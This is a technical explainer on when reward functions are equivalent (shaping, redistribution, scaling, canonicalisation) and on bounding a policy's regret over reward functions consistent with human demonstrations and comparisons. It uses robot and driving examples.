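With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function on transitions has 300 dimensions. By the theorem, redistribution accounts for 270 of them and shaping for another 10, which leaves 20 that can affect how policies rank.

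As with the cleaning robot, two reward functions can rank fixed choices alike but disagree about policies that choose at random. Suppose one resident gives the long way a reward of 1, the path 0.9 and the lawn 0, while another gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the three routes in the same order, and a robot that takes the long way half the time and the lawn the other half earns 0.5 from each. But the first resident prefers a robot that always takes the path, and the second prefers the random robot, so the two reward functions are not treated as one. This is the right result, because always taking the path has a regret of 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second.

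### Same ranking or same best policies

These two residents do agree that the best policy is to go the long way every time. If a tester merged all reward functions with the same optimal policies, only one of them would stay in the class. With ε set at 0.5, the robot on the path would then pass or fail depending on which resident the tester happened to keep.

Ng and colleagues stated their shaping theorem for optimal policies, but shaping also preserves the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that if adding a fixed term preserves the optimal policies of every reward function, it preserves the whole ranking too. Under the zero reward, all policies are optimal. They must all remain optimal when the term is added, so the term gives every policy the same return and adding it to any reward function leaves the ranking unchanged.

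For a particular pair of reward functions, however, agreement about the optimal policies says little about the rest of the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when some function ψ satisfies, for every state and action,

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here ψ(s) is the value of state s under R₂, and it can be anything. An optimal action has to achieve that value and any other action has to fall short of it, but the condition does not limit by how much. A small detour under R₁ can be a disaster under R₂. They also show that, except when there is just one state with two actions, some reward functions share their optimal policies but not their rankings.

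A claim that regret is at most ε therefore needs the same ranking, unless ε = 0. A policy has zero regret exactly when it takes only optimal actions in the states it visits, so in that case knowing which actions are optimal is enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to preserve the whole ranking. Training often stops short of an optimal policy, and the ranking of imperfect policies then matters.

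Reward functions that rank policies alike can still differ in scale. Shaping and redistribution preserve regret exactly, but scaling does not, so before merging scaled copies the tester must put all the reward functions on a common scale or use proportional regret. If the numbers have a real unit, such as pounds of damage to the garden, scaled copies should stay separate. A resident who stands to lose £10 and one who stands to lose £1,000 may rank all the robots alike, but only the second could lose more than a limit of £50.

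### A new discount factor or new surroundings

The terms in the telescoping sum cancel only if the return and the shaping term use the same discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the shaped rewards from the left/right example give a return of −4.5 + 0.5 × 6 = −1.5 for going left and 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.0 for going right, so right is better. Under the original reward, the returns at γ = 0.5 are 0.5 for left and 0 for right, so left is better. The two reward functions are therefore duplicates at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5.

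A small change in the discount factor can reverse the order. With potentials of −5 and +5, the order flips once γ drops below about 0.82, but with −50 and +50 it has already flipped at 0.89, where left returns 0.39 and right 0.5. Skalse and Abate explain that shaping moves reward to earlier or later steps, and that a postponed reward has to be larger to make up for discounting. Changing the discount factor makes this compensation wrong, and larger potentials make the error larger. They prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, as long as actions have some influence on the next state. Every group of reward functions that shaping makes equivalent at one discount factor contains pairs whose policy rankings at the other are arbitrarily close to opposite. A tester who lowers γ to shorten the simulations therefore has to work out again which reward functions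 to merge.

Redistribution depends in the same way on the transition probabilities, or dynamics. On wet ground the robot might leave a rut three times in four. The reward from the resident who gives −4 for a rut then averages −3 per crossing, while the reward from the resident who gives −1 for every crossing still averages −1. A third resident, who likes ruts, might give +8 for a rut and −4 for a clean crossing. That reward averages −1 on dry ground, the same as the other two, but +5 on wet ground. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change, redistribution under the old probabilities can give the action any expected reward under the new ones.

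A small change in the dynamics can reverse a whole ranking. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each move, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. The attempt has an expected reward of 1 under both. If the floor is no longer slippery, the robot always moves straight right, which gives a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

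A tester could avoid the problem by allowing only reward functions that depend only on the state and action, since no two of these differ by redistribution alone. But such functions can represent the resident who minds ruts only by a flat −1 per crossing, which is correct only on dry ground. Skalse and Abate point out that such a restriction helps only if the person's true reward satisfies it.

The same difficulty arises outside robotics, in models of travel behaviour. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of such models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward function can reproduce drivers' present routes without giving credible predictions about a toll or a road closure.

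A safety claim that covers new environments therefore needs smaller groups of equivalent reward functions. The table lists the changes a tester can safely ignore.

| What stays fixed across the claim | Changes that can be ignored |
|---|---|
| Discount factor and dynamics | Scaling, shaping, redistribution |
| Discount factor only | Scaling, shaping |
| Dynamics only | Scaling, redistribution, adding a constant on endless runs |
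| Neither | Scaling, adding a constant on endless runs |

Shaping doesn't change how policies rank under new dynamics, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) contains no probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions differ only by shaping and scaling exactly when they rank every pair of probability distributions over runs from the same starting state the same way. This condition is slightly stricter than a tester needs. Suppose a reward function rewards only one action in one state, giving 1 if the system stays put and 0.5 if it moves to a certain other state. Swapping the two numbers gives a reward function that ranks policies the same way under any dynamics, but shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. A tester who keeps both will test a duplicate but won't miss any alternatives.

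### Adding a constant

When runs never end, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. A potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state makes the shaping term equal to c, which raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if all runs have the same fixed length, because every policy then receives the constant the same number of times.

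Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when the policy affects how long a run lasts. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot assigns a reward of 1 each to the attic and the kitchen and −1 to the bedroom, and the run ends when the robot has finished its last room. The best policy cleans the attic and the kitchen. If a tester adds 2 to every room to get rid of the negative number, the rewards become 3, 3 and 1, and the best policy cleans all three rooms. The robot now gets an extra 2 for each room it cleans, which outweighs the −1 for the bedroom, so the new rewards favor cleaning a room the owner wanted it to stay out of.

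Adding a constant to every step's reward can also favor delay. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for handing over the parcel, which ends the run, and 0 on every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the second step returns 0.9 and a delivery on the fourth step about 0.73. Adding 1 to every step's reward raises these returns to 2.8 and about 4.17, and a robot that never delivers earns 10.

The argument can fail when a run ends, because a run of T steps keeps the last term of the telescoping sum, γᵀΦ(s_T), and the policy can influence both T and the final state. In the left/right example, if the run ended on arrival at M, going right would collect the 4.5 but not the −5 that cancels it. Setting the potential to 0 in every terminal state, where a run can end, removes the leftover term. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the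 only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. Adding a constant c to every reward fails the requirement because the corresponding potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including terminal ones. The tester should therefore decide which states are terminal before merging reward functions.

A learned reward may already contain an arbitrary constant added at every step. People often compare two clips of equal length, and most learning methods assume that the choice depends only on the sum of the rewards in each clip. The constant adds the same amount to both sums, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that when runs from the same state can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons under this assumption may fail to recover a reward function with the right optimal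 policies.

### Choosing one representative

Checking every pair in a long list of reward functions for equivalence is slow. Canonicalisation replaces each function with a standard representative of its group, so that equivalent functions become identical. Skalse and Abate require a canonicalisation rule to be linear, to change a reward function only by shaping and redistribution, and to give two reward functions the same representative if and only if they differ only in those ways. A separate, later step accounts for scaling.

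One such rule is value-adjusted levelling, which *STARC* (2023) sets out. It works as follows.

1. Choose a reference policy and use it for every reward function. It need not be a good policy.
2. For the reward function R, compute V(s), the expected discounted reward from each state s onwards when the system follows the reference policy.
3. Shape R with V as the potential, which gives R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).
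4. For each state and action, replace this number with its average over the possible next states.

The result is known as the advantage of an action, which is the gain or loss from taking that action once and then following the reference policy, compared with following the reference policy all along. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also obtains the advantage by using a policy's values as the potential. Shaping with Φ lowers both the value of taking an action in s and the value of s itself by Φ(s), and redistribution changes neither value, so the advantage is the same for every reward function in a group.

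In the left/right example at γ = 0.9, suppose the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability. Under the original reward, L is worth 1, M is worth 0 and the starting state is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45. The representative gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = 0.45 for going left, −0.45 for going right, and 0 for both second steps. Under the shaped reward, L is worth 6, M is worth −5 and the starting state is still worth 0.45. Going left gets −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.45 = 0.45, going right gets 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 − 0.45 = −0.45, and the second steps again get 0, so both reward functions have the same representative.

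At γ = 0.5, the rule correctly treats the original and shaped rewards as different, because they rank left and right in opposite orders. The original reward gives 0.25 for left and −0.25 for right, while the shaped reward gives −1.75 for left and 1.75 for right.

The tester can remove scale by dividing the representative by the gap between its highest and lowest returns, which turns regret into proportional regret. In the example at γ = 0.9, that gap is 0.9, so left gets 0.5 and right gets −0.5. If the gap is 0, the representative is 0 everywhere and no policy has any regret. The tester can drop such a reward function because it can't produce a counterexample.

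If the claim covers new dynamics, the tester should leave out step 4. Steps 1 to 3 remove shaping but keep the difference between a rut and a clean crossing. The tester can compute V under any dynamics, as long as they are the same for every reward function. In large environments, the tester can estimate V from simulated runs. One alternative canonicalisation rule picks the smallest member of each group, which is useful for measuring distances between reward functions.

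Canonicalisation also reveals limits on a class that depend on how a reward function is written. A class that allows only values between 0 and 1 includes the original left/right reward but excludes the shaped one, which contains a 6 and a −5, although both express the same preferences. The sensible rule is to keep a group if any member satisfies the limits, even if its representative does not.

Liu and colleagues use a system with two actions, both leading to the same next state, to show how merging affects a worst-case search. Each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1, so the class of reward functions forms a square. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so only their difference matters, and merging reduces the square to a line segment on which the difference runs from −1 to 1. If a policy takes the first action with probability x, its worst regret is the larger of x and 1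 − x, whether the tester searches the square or the segment.

Unlike regret, worst-case return can change when rewards are merged, and the result depends on which representatives are chosen. Over the square, the worst-case return is 0 for every policy, because both rewards may be 0. If each representative sets the second action's reward to 0, the worst-case return becomes −x, and a different choice of representatives gives another value. Liu and colleagues prove that merging leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, but they use a convention that regret doesn't need: the potential averages to 0 over the starting states, so that shaping cannot shift any return.

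The reward that best represents a group in a search may be hard for people to understand. A resident can make sense of "1 for reaching the end through L", but not of a table containing −4.5, 6, 4.5 and −5. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a way to look for a more readable reward in the same group by training a neural network to supply the potential. A tester can therefore run the search on canonical rewards, then translate any counterexample into a simpler form before asking whether a person might hold it.

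## Keeping only rewards that fit the evidence

Merging duplicates leaves one reward function for each way of ranking policies, including one for a householder who wants parcels left in the flower bed. To exclude reward functions that don't fit the actual residents, the tester needs evidence about what those residents want. Suppose a resident steers the delivery robot by hand for a few weeks, and also watches pairs of videos and picks the better delivery in each. The reward functions that explain all of these choices form the feasible set, which the tester can adopt as the reward class. This set rarely shrinks to one reward function. Under partial identifiability, several would remain however much data the resident provided.

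### What each observation rules out

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each observation as a constraint on the unknown reward. The constraint depends on a model of how people act on what they want. In the table, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, J is return, as before, and G is the total reward of a single run.

| Evidence | Assumption about the person | Reward functions that remain |
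|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Optimal | J(π_E, R) equals the best possible return |
| Demonstrations | Nearly optimal | J(π_E, R) is within t of the best possible return |
| Demonstrations | Noisily rational | π_E maximises return plus β times entropy |
| Run 1 chosen over run 2 | Never makes a mistake | G(run 1) ≥ G(run 2) |
| Run 1 chosen with frequency q | Mistakes are likelier when the runs are close | q = e^G(run 1) / (e^G(run 1) + e^G(run 2)) |

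Entropy measures how random the choices are, so a noisily rational person favours better actions but has some chance of taking any action. In a one-off choice, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(reward/β), where β is the noise level.

The rewards of the lawn, the path and the long way are l, p and w, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the resident always steers the long way. If the resident is optimal, w is at least as large as l and p, and the robot on the path has a regret of w − p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that the resident is noisily rational and takes the long way 70 times in 100, the path 20 times and the lawn 10 times. Then w − p must be β × ln(70/20), or about 1.25β, so the robot's regret is a single number.

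That number still depends on β. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices alone cannot separate the scale of a person's reward from the noise level. With ε at 0.5, the robot passes if β is 0.2 and fails if β is 0.6. The tester has to get β from another source or state the limit in units of β.

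If the demonstrator's return is within t of the best possible, so is the return of a policy that copies the demonstrator, whichever feasible reward is the true one. Counterexamples with regret above t can therefore only come from places where the tested policy departs from the demonstrations.

With several observations, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets that each one allows, so adding an observation never enlarges it. But even an observation that shrinks the set may not help the safety claim. Suppose the resident who always steers the long way also prefers a video of the path to a video of the lawn. The first observation leaves a third of all the combinations of l, p and w, and the two together leave a sixth. But l = 0, p = 0, w = 1 fits both, so the worst regret of the robot on the path is still 1.

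Asking the resident to compare whole policies, a kind of evidence that Lazzati and Metelli add to the usual ones, would lower the worst case much more. Suppose the resident prefers a robot that always takes the path to one that tosses a coin to choose between the long way and the lawn. Then p ≥ (w + l)/2, so w − p is at most (w − l)/2, which cannot exceed 0.5. This one answer halves the worst case, so the robot passes at ε = 0.5.

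Many answers are redundant because other answers already imply them. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences and removed the redundant ones. One of the resulting tests kept six questions and still classified every candidate reward correctly. A small pilot with real people's answers reached 72 per cent accuracy, which illustrates that the assumed model of behaviour is uncertain.

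### What noisy choices reveal

In a sequence of decisions, a person may take an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and an observer sees only the action. Set β to 1 and let V(s) be the highest total the person can expect from state s, including the entropy bonus. For a noisily rational person, the log of the probability of taking action a in state s is

log π_E(a | s) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

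Moving the V terms to the other side gives

expected value of R(s, a, s′) = log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected value of V(s′).

The terms in V are the expected value of a shaping term with potential −V. So every reward function that explains the behaviour is the log of the action probabilities plus shaping, apart from redistribution among the possible next states, and any two differ only by shaping and redistribution. Conversely, reward functions that differ only in these ways explain the same behaviour, because shaping changes the value of every action in a state equally, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

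*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the result to two fields that long worked on the same model under different names. Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002 for economists, who attribute the randomness to utility shocks that the observer can't see. Cao and colleagues gave the version with an entropy bonus in 2021. Economists who need a single reward function often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. This assumption picks one reward function from the feasible set by convention, without new evidence about the others.

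A tester often doesn't need to pick one. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using the log of the action probabilities as the reward gives the correct difference in return between any two policies. In the one-off example, the logs are −0.36 for the long way and −1.61 for the path, which again gives a regret of 1.25. They also derive confidence intervals for these differences when the record of behaviour is finite. The result also covers some changes, such as closing off a route, because removing an action doesn't alter where the remaining actions lead.

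If the noise model is right, a long enough record determines a policy's regret in the environment where the tester made the record. Searching the feasible set for a counterexample there would be pointless, because every reward function in the set gives the same regret. This no longer holds if the discount factor or transition probabilities change.

### Places the demonstrator never goes

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions and adds a second source of ambiguity. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, noisily rational behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes in places the demonstrator reaches with probability zero.

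With finitely many states and actions, a noisily rational person tries everything eventually, so the only places the evidence doesn't cover are those that no policy can reach. These places don't affect a claim about the same environment, but they matter when the environment changes. Suppose a locked gate separates the garden from a neighbour's pond. The weeks of steering contain no information about what the resident thinks of a robot in the pond, so the feasible set includes rewards that favour it. If the claim covers days when someone leaves the gate open, all those rewards count when testing it.

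Continuous actions allow another kind of counterexample. If the resident's steering angle varies smoothly, any exact angle has probability zero. Suppose a robot always turns by exactly 12 degrees, and a reward function matches an ordinary one except that it subtracts 100 at exactly 12 degrees. Both reward functions predict the same steering by the resident, but the robot fails badly under the altered one. This counterexample is vacuous because a tester could construct one like it for any fixed angle. Allowing only rewards that vary continuously with the angle rules it out.

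An optimal demonstrator's behaviour rules out far fewer reward functions, because the demonstrator avoids states that the tested policy could easily reach. Skalse and colleagues show in their 2023 paper on invariance that the reward in these unvisited states is almost unconstrained, as long as entering them does not look attractive from the states the demonstrator does visit. For example, a reward of 10 for digging up the flower bed is feasible if driving into it carries a penalty of 20. If somebody then places the robot in the flower bed, that reward function favours digging.

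Suppose taking the long way is worth 1 and the resident, who acts optimally, never crosses the lawn. The demonstrations show only that crossing it is worth some number x no greater than 1. A robot that crosses the lawn on one delivery in ten has a regret of (1 − x)/10. This regret is 0 if x = 1 and 10 if x = −99, and both values of x fit the demonstrations perfectly.

This matters for safety because skilled people avoid danger. A good driver's record contains no crashes, so it shows that crashing is no better than driving on, but not how much worse it is. Demonstrations therefore contain the least information about the states in which a mistake would do the most harm. Comparisons can fill part of the gap, since a resident can judge a simulated delivery through the flower bed without a real one taking place.

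### Comparing the evidence with the claim

Ambiguity in the reward is harmless if every feasible reward gives the same verdict on the policy. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever the tester wants to know, such as whether the policy's regret exceeds ε. The data are sufficient if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

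f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If the condition fails, there are two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish, and the policy passes under one but fails under the other. The second is a possible counterexample if both fit the evidence gathered so far. A tester can ignore differences between reward functions that don't affect the claim, and can use the data to rule out differences that show up in behaviour.

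Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions still fit each kind of data from a single environment, even when the tester has an unlimited amount of it.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal demonstrator | How much worse other actions are, and nearly everything in unvisited states |
| Runs by a noisily rational demonstrator | Shaping, redistribution and unreachable transitions |
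| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and unreachable transitions |
| Noisy choices between pieces of runs of any length | Impossible transitions only |
| Error-free choices between pieces of runs | Always scale, and in some environments much of the spacing between rewards |

Shaping, redistribution and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions do not affect regret in the same environment. The three noisy kinds of data are therefore enough to support a claim about regret once the noise level is known, but runs by an optimal demonstrator are not.

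Error-free choices are not enough either, because a person's mistakes reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a noisy resident picks the path over the lawn nine times in ten, the rewards for the two differ by ln 9, or about 2.2; if six times in ten, by about 0.4. An error-free resident would pick the path every time in both cases. The two residents from the discussion of duplicates, who value the path at 0.9 and 0.1 but agree about the other routes, would give identical error-free answers about single routes. At ε = 0.5, the robot on the path passes under one resident's reward function and fails under the other's, so the two functions are a live pair. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy answers depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

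When the claim covers new conditions, more differences between reward functions matter. The resident who gives −4 for a rut and the one who gives −1 for every crossing value a crossing equally on dry ground, because one dry crossing in four leaves a rut. Suppose only the lawn and the path are open, and the path is worth −2 to both. At β = 1, both would steer across the lawn on 73 per cent of deliveries, however long the dry weather lasted. A robot that always crosses the lawn has no regret under either reward function.

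On wet ground, a crossing leaves ruts three times in four. It is then worth −3 to the resident who minds ruts, and the robot's regret under that resident's reward is 1. Its regret under the other resident's reward is still 0. If the claim covers wet weather and ε is 0.5, the reward of the resident who minds ruts is a counterexample that no amount of dry-weather data could have excluded.

Results from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest a way to find such cases systematically when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the directions in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour are the same whatever the true weights are. In the example, let the features be crossings and ruts. Behaviour on dry ground depends only on the crossing weight plus a quarter of the rut weight, so raising the crossing weight by 1 and lowering the rut weight by 4 does not change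 it. A tester can compute these directions once, shift the learned weights along them, and check whether the policy's regret changes in any environment that the claim covers. More demonstrations improve the estimate only in the other directions, where the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations.

### The worst case over the feasible set

The test of sufficiency gives only a yes or a no. A pair of rewards with regrets of 0.49 and 0.51 fails just as a pair with regrets of 0 and 10 does, provided ε lies between the two regrets in each pair. Lazzati and Metelli instead assign a loss to each possible decision under each reward, and take the largest loss over the feasible set. If the decision is which policy to deploy and the loss is regret, this largest loss is the quantity in the safety claim, with the feasible set as the reward class.

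They criticise the usual practice in reward learning, which is to optimise an arbitrary member of the feasible set as though it were the true reward, without estimating how badly the result could do under the other members. They propose choosing the decision whose largest loss across that set is smallest. If even that loss is too high, the evidence is too weak for the purpose, and the remedy is to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. When the decision is which reward function to report, the best choice by this standard can lie outside the feasible set, so a reward learned this way may not fit the evidence.

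Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower question of how strongly a person prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂. The strength of this preference is J(π₁, R) − J(π₂, R), and the algorithm finds the range of values that the evidence allows.

1. Estimate from recorded runs how often each policy visits each state and action, and explore the environments of the demonstrations to learn their dynamics.
2. Search the feasible set for the smallest difference, m, and the largest, M. Each search alternates between adjusting the reward to push the difference down or up, and adjusting penalties so that breaking a constraint costs more.
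3. Report the midpoint (M + m)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

The difference is linear in the reward and the constraints describe a convex set, so any local optimum the searches find is also a global one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof requires at least one reward function that satisfies every constraint with some slack. This means t has to be above 0, because requiring the demonstrator to be exactly optimal leaves no slack, since no policy does better than the best one.

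One example applies the method to a simulated road with three lanes, where each cell holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A simulated person, Alice, values the three objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The question is how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left over five steps, and the true answer is 0.39. Rob-ReL received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs, all consistent with Alice's reward.

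These six observations are consistent with any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The answer could be positive or negative, so someone with the same record as Alice might prefer steering left. Rob-ReL's estimate is 0.2, which could be off by as much as 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64, if it lay at one end of the range and the true value lay at the other.

The same calculation can be used to find counterexamples. Let π₂ be the policy under test and π₁ a rival. If M exceeds ε, the reward that attains M is a counterexample to the claim. On Alice's road with ε = 0.5, the evidence is too weak to clear either policy, because steering right might be better than steering left by 1.02, and steering left might be better than steering right by 0.62. But M ≤ ε would not prove the claim, because a different rival might beat π₂ by more than ε. Covering all rivals requires the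 much harder exact search that Regan and Boutilier describe.

The two extreme rewards rank the policies differently, so the next question for Alice is which policy is better. If she said steering right is better, the range would shrink to between 0 and 1.02, and the estimate would become 0.51, with a maximum error of 0.51. Her answer would settle the sign, but steering left would still fail at ε = 0.5.

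### Rewards on the boundary

Constraints of the form "at least as good as" allow reward functions that score the compared options equally, including the zero reward at the extreme. Brown and colleagues distinguish two sets of reward functions. The consistent reward set of a policy contains every reward function under which that policy is optimal. The aligned reward set of a person's reward R contains every R′ whose optimal policies are all optimal under R.

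Suppose the person wants the robot to go the long way. A reward of 1 for the long way, 1 for the path and 0 for the lawn is consistent with that, because going the long way is optimal under it. It is not aligned, because a robot trained on it could take the path and earn the same reward. Lowering the reward for the path to 0.9 makes it aligned. A learned reward can therefore fit all the demonstrations without determining whether a system trained on it will behave like the demonstrator.

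When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between an optimal action and another action defines a flat boundary in the space of weights. The consistent set includes the boundaries, where the two actions tie. Brown and colleagues prove that a reward is aligned if the optimal action is strictly better in every such comparison.

Ties can also make a safety test pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a resident says that the long way is at least as good as the path, and the path at least as good as the lawn. The resident then says by mistake that the lawn is at least as good as the long way. Only reward functions that value all three equally fit these answers. No policy has any regret under those functions, so every robot passes. If the tester instead reads each answer as a strict preference, no reward function fits, which reveals the contradiction.

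Near-ties cause the opposite problem when the tester uses proportional regret. A reward of 0.001 for the long way and 0 for the other routes fits a resident who always goes the long way. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst returns turns the 0.001 into 1, so the robot on the path appears to fail completely because of a tiny preference. To prevent this, the tester can require the demonstrated action to win by a minimum margin, measured before rescaling. Noisy data often make this requirement unnecessary. At β = 1, a resident this close to indifferent would use each route about a third of the time, so the reward doesn't fit a resident who goes the long way 70 times in 100.

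### Evidence from several environments

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each reveals something the other does not. Within one environment, however, most kinds of data fail to reveal similar things. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments instead, and cite work by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues in which this reduced the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli's feasible sets allow this directly, since each observation can come with its own starting state and dynamics.

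The two residents who disagree about ruts show why it works. In dry weather, the resident's choices show only that a crossing beats the path by 1. If the resident steers across the lawn on 27 per cent of deliveries in wet weather, a crossing there must be worse than the path by 1. Wet ground raises the probability of a rut by 0.5 and lowers the value of a crossing by 2, so a rut must be worse than a clean crossing by 4. So if ruts appear with probability q, a crossing beats the path by 2 − 4q. Choices in two kinds of weather are therefore enough to determine the lawn-crossing robot's regret on every kind of ground.

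The resident who minds crossings but not ruts would still cross on 73 per cent of wet deliveries. Just ten wet deliveries would typically favour the true reward over the other by about 100 to 1, but even ten thousand dry ones would not change the odds.

Brown and colleagues report a bound by Amin and Singh (2016) on how many environments might be needed in general, for an observer who can design environments at will and see the person's complete optimal policy in each. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and the logarithm of the desired precision, so doubling the number of states adds only a constant number of environments. Few residents would supply a complete optimal policy for even one invented garden, so the bound is best read as showing that the ambiguity can be resolved in principle.

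Which environments are used matters as much as how many there are. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a noisily rational follower who responds to it, such as a ranger patrol and poachers. The reward is used here to predict the follower's behaviour, but the difficulty is the same. If the patrol keeps to one strategy, the poachers' responses reveal only how they value each option on average against that strategy, just as dry-weather steering reveals only an average over ruts and clean crossings.

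Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader sticks to any single strategy, no method can guarantee with a probability above one half that the leader's eventual loss falls below a certain fixed amount, however long the record. Their algorithm varies the leader's strategy to draw out informative responses, and the loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions. A tester with two reward functions that still fit the evidence can apply the same idea by looking for conditions in which they would lead to different choices, and asking the resident to steer toward those conditions.

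## Setting how far an alternative may lie from the learned reward

Even after weeks of steering and many comparisons, the feasible set may contain reward functions that no resident would recognise. Its edges also depend on a model of behaviour that is only roughly right. A tester can narrow the class further by allowing only alternatives within a certain distance of the learned reward. This requires choosing both the maximum distance and how to measure it. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the maximum, because two reward functions can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

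Researchers have measured the distance between an alternative and the learned reward in three ways: by the largest difference in total reward over any run, by the correlation between the two rewards in the places an existing policy visits, and by comparing how the two rewards rank policies.

### A uniform bound on the error

Sadigh and colleagues set the limit with a single number, δ. Their autonomous car plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again, each time using the learned reward to predict what the human driver will do. For a fixed start and fixed actions by the car, let R(u) be the total learned reward for a sequence u of human actions, and let R′(u) be the total under the driver's true reward. The class contains every R′ that stays within δ of R for every start, every sequence of car actions and every sequence of human actions. R′ need not be a weighted sum of the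 five features, so the class allows for a feature that the designers forgot and for a driver who differs from the drivers in the data.

The falsification problem is to find the human actions that give the car its lowest reward, on condition that some R′ in the class makes those actions the driver's best choice. Searching over all such functions directly would be hopeless. Sadigh and colleagues prove that the tester can skip it, because u is the best choice under some R′ in the class exactly when

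R(u) > R* − 2δ,

where R* is the highest learned total. The tester only has to search the action sequences whose learned reward stays within 2δ of its optimum.

For the proof, let u* be the best sequence under the learned reward. If u is the best sequence under R′, then

R(u) > R′(u) − δ ≥ R′(u*) − δ > R(u*) − 2δ.

Conversely, if u satisfies the condition, add δ to the learned reward at u and subtract δ at every other sequence. The new total at u is above R* − δ, and no other sequence can exceed R* − δ, so u is now the best choice. (This reward lies exactly δ away and the class requires less than δ, but the condition on u is strict, so a slightly smaller number works too.)

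For example, suppose the reward learned for a neighbour walking a dog is 1 for stepping aside and 0.9 for walking on. Any δ above 0.05 then allows an alternative reward under which the neighbour prefers to walk straight at the robot.

Sadigh and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator, where each search took about a quarter of a second. In both scenarios the cars avoid each other if the driver follows the learned reward.

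- In the lane change, δ = 0.025 produces a riskier manoeuvre and δ = 0.15 a collision. The break-even distance, at which the first collision appears, is 0.11.
- At the intersection, δ = 0.015 brings the cars closer together and δ = 0.05 makes them collide. The break-even distance is 0.025.

Past the break-even distance, at least one reward function in the class leads to a collision. Sadigh and colleagues write as if every reward function that far away did so, but their theorem doesn't support that. The two figures may also be too high. Any collision the solver finds is genuine, but the solver can get stuck at local optima and miss a collision at a smaller δ. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that local optima caused the bumps in their curve for the intersection.

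### Estimating the bound from comparisons

To find a reasonable δ, Sadigh and colleagues asked for 100 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Suppose the learned reward puts trajectory B 0.3 above trajectory A, but the person prefers A. The learned reward must then overrate B relative to A by more than 0.3. If the person prefers B instead, any such overrating must be less than 0.3. Each answer therefore shows whether an unknown difference in error is above or below a known number. If the differences all come from one distribution, the tester can estimate that distribution by sorting the known numbers and fitting the rising curve that makes the answers most probable.

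The comparisons reveal only differences between errors, but the theorem still holds if the class only requires the gap in reward between any two trajectories to be within 2δ of the learned gap. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward therefore doesn't change an alternative's distance from the learned reward.

They chose δ = 0.1 from the fitted curve. At that distance the intersection fails and the lane change passes, though only by 0.01. It is unclear how much to trust δ = 0.1, because they define ε as the tolerated error (the chance that a difference exceeds 2δ) and 1 − ε as the confidence level, but then report a "confidence level of ε = 0.74". About a quarter of the differences exceed 2δ if 0.74 is the confidence level, but about three quarters do if it is the tolerated error.

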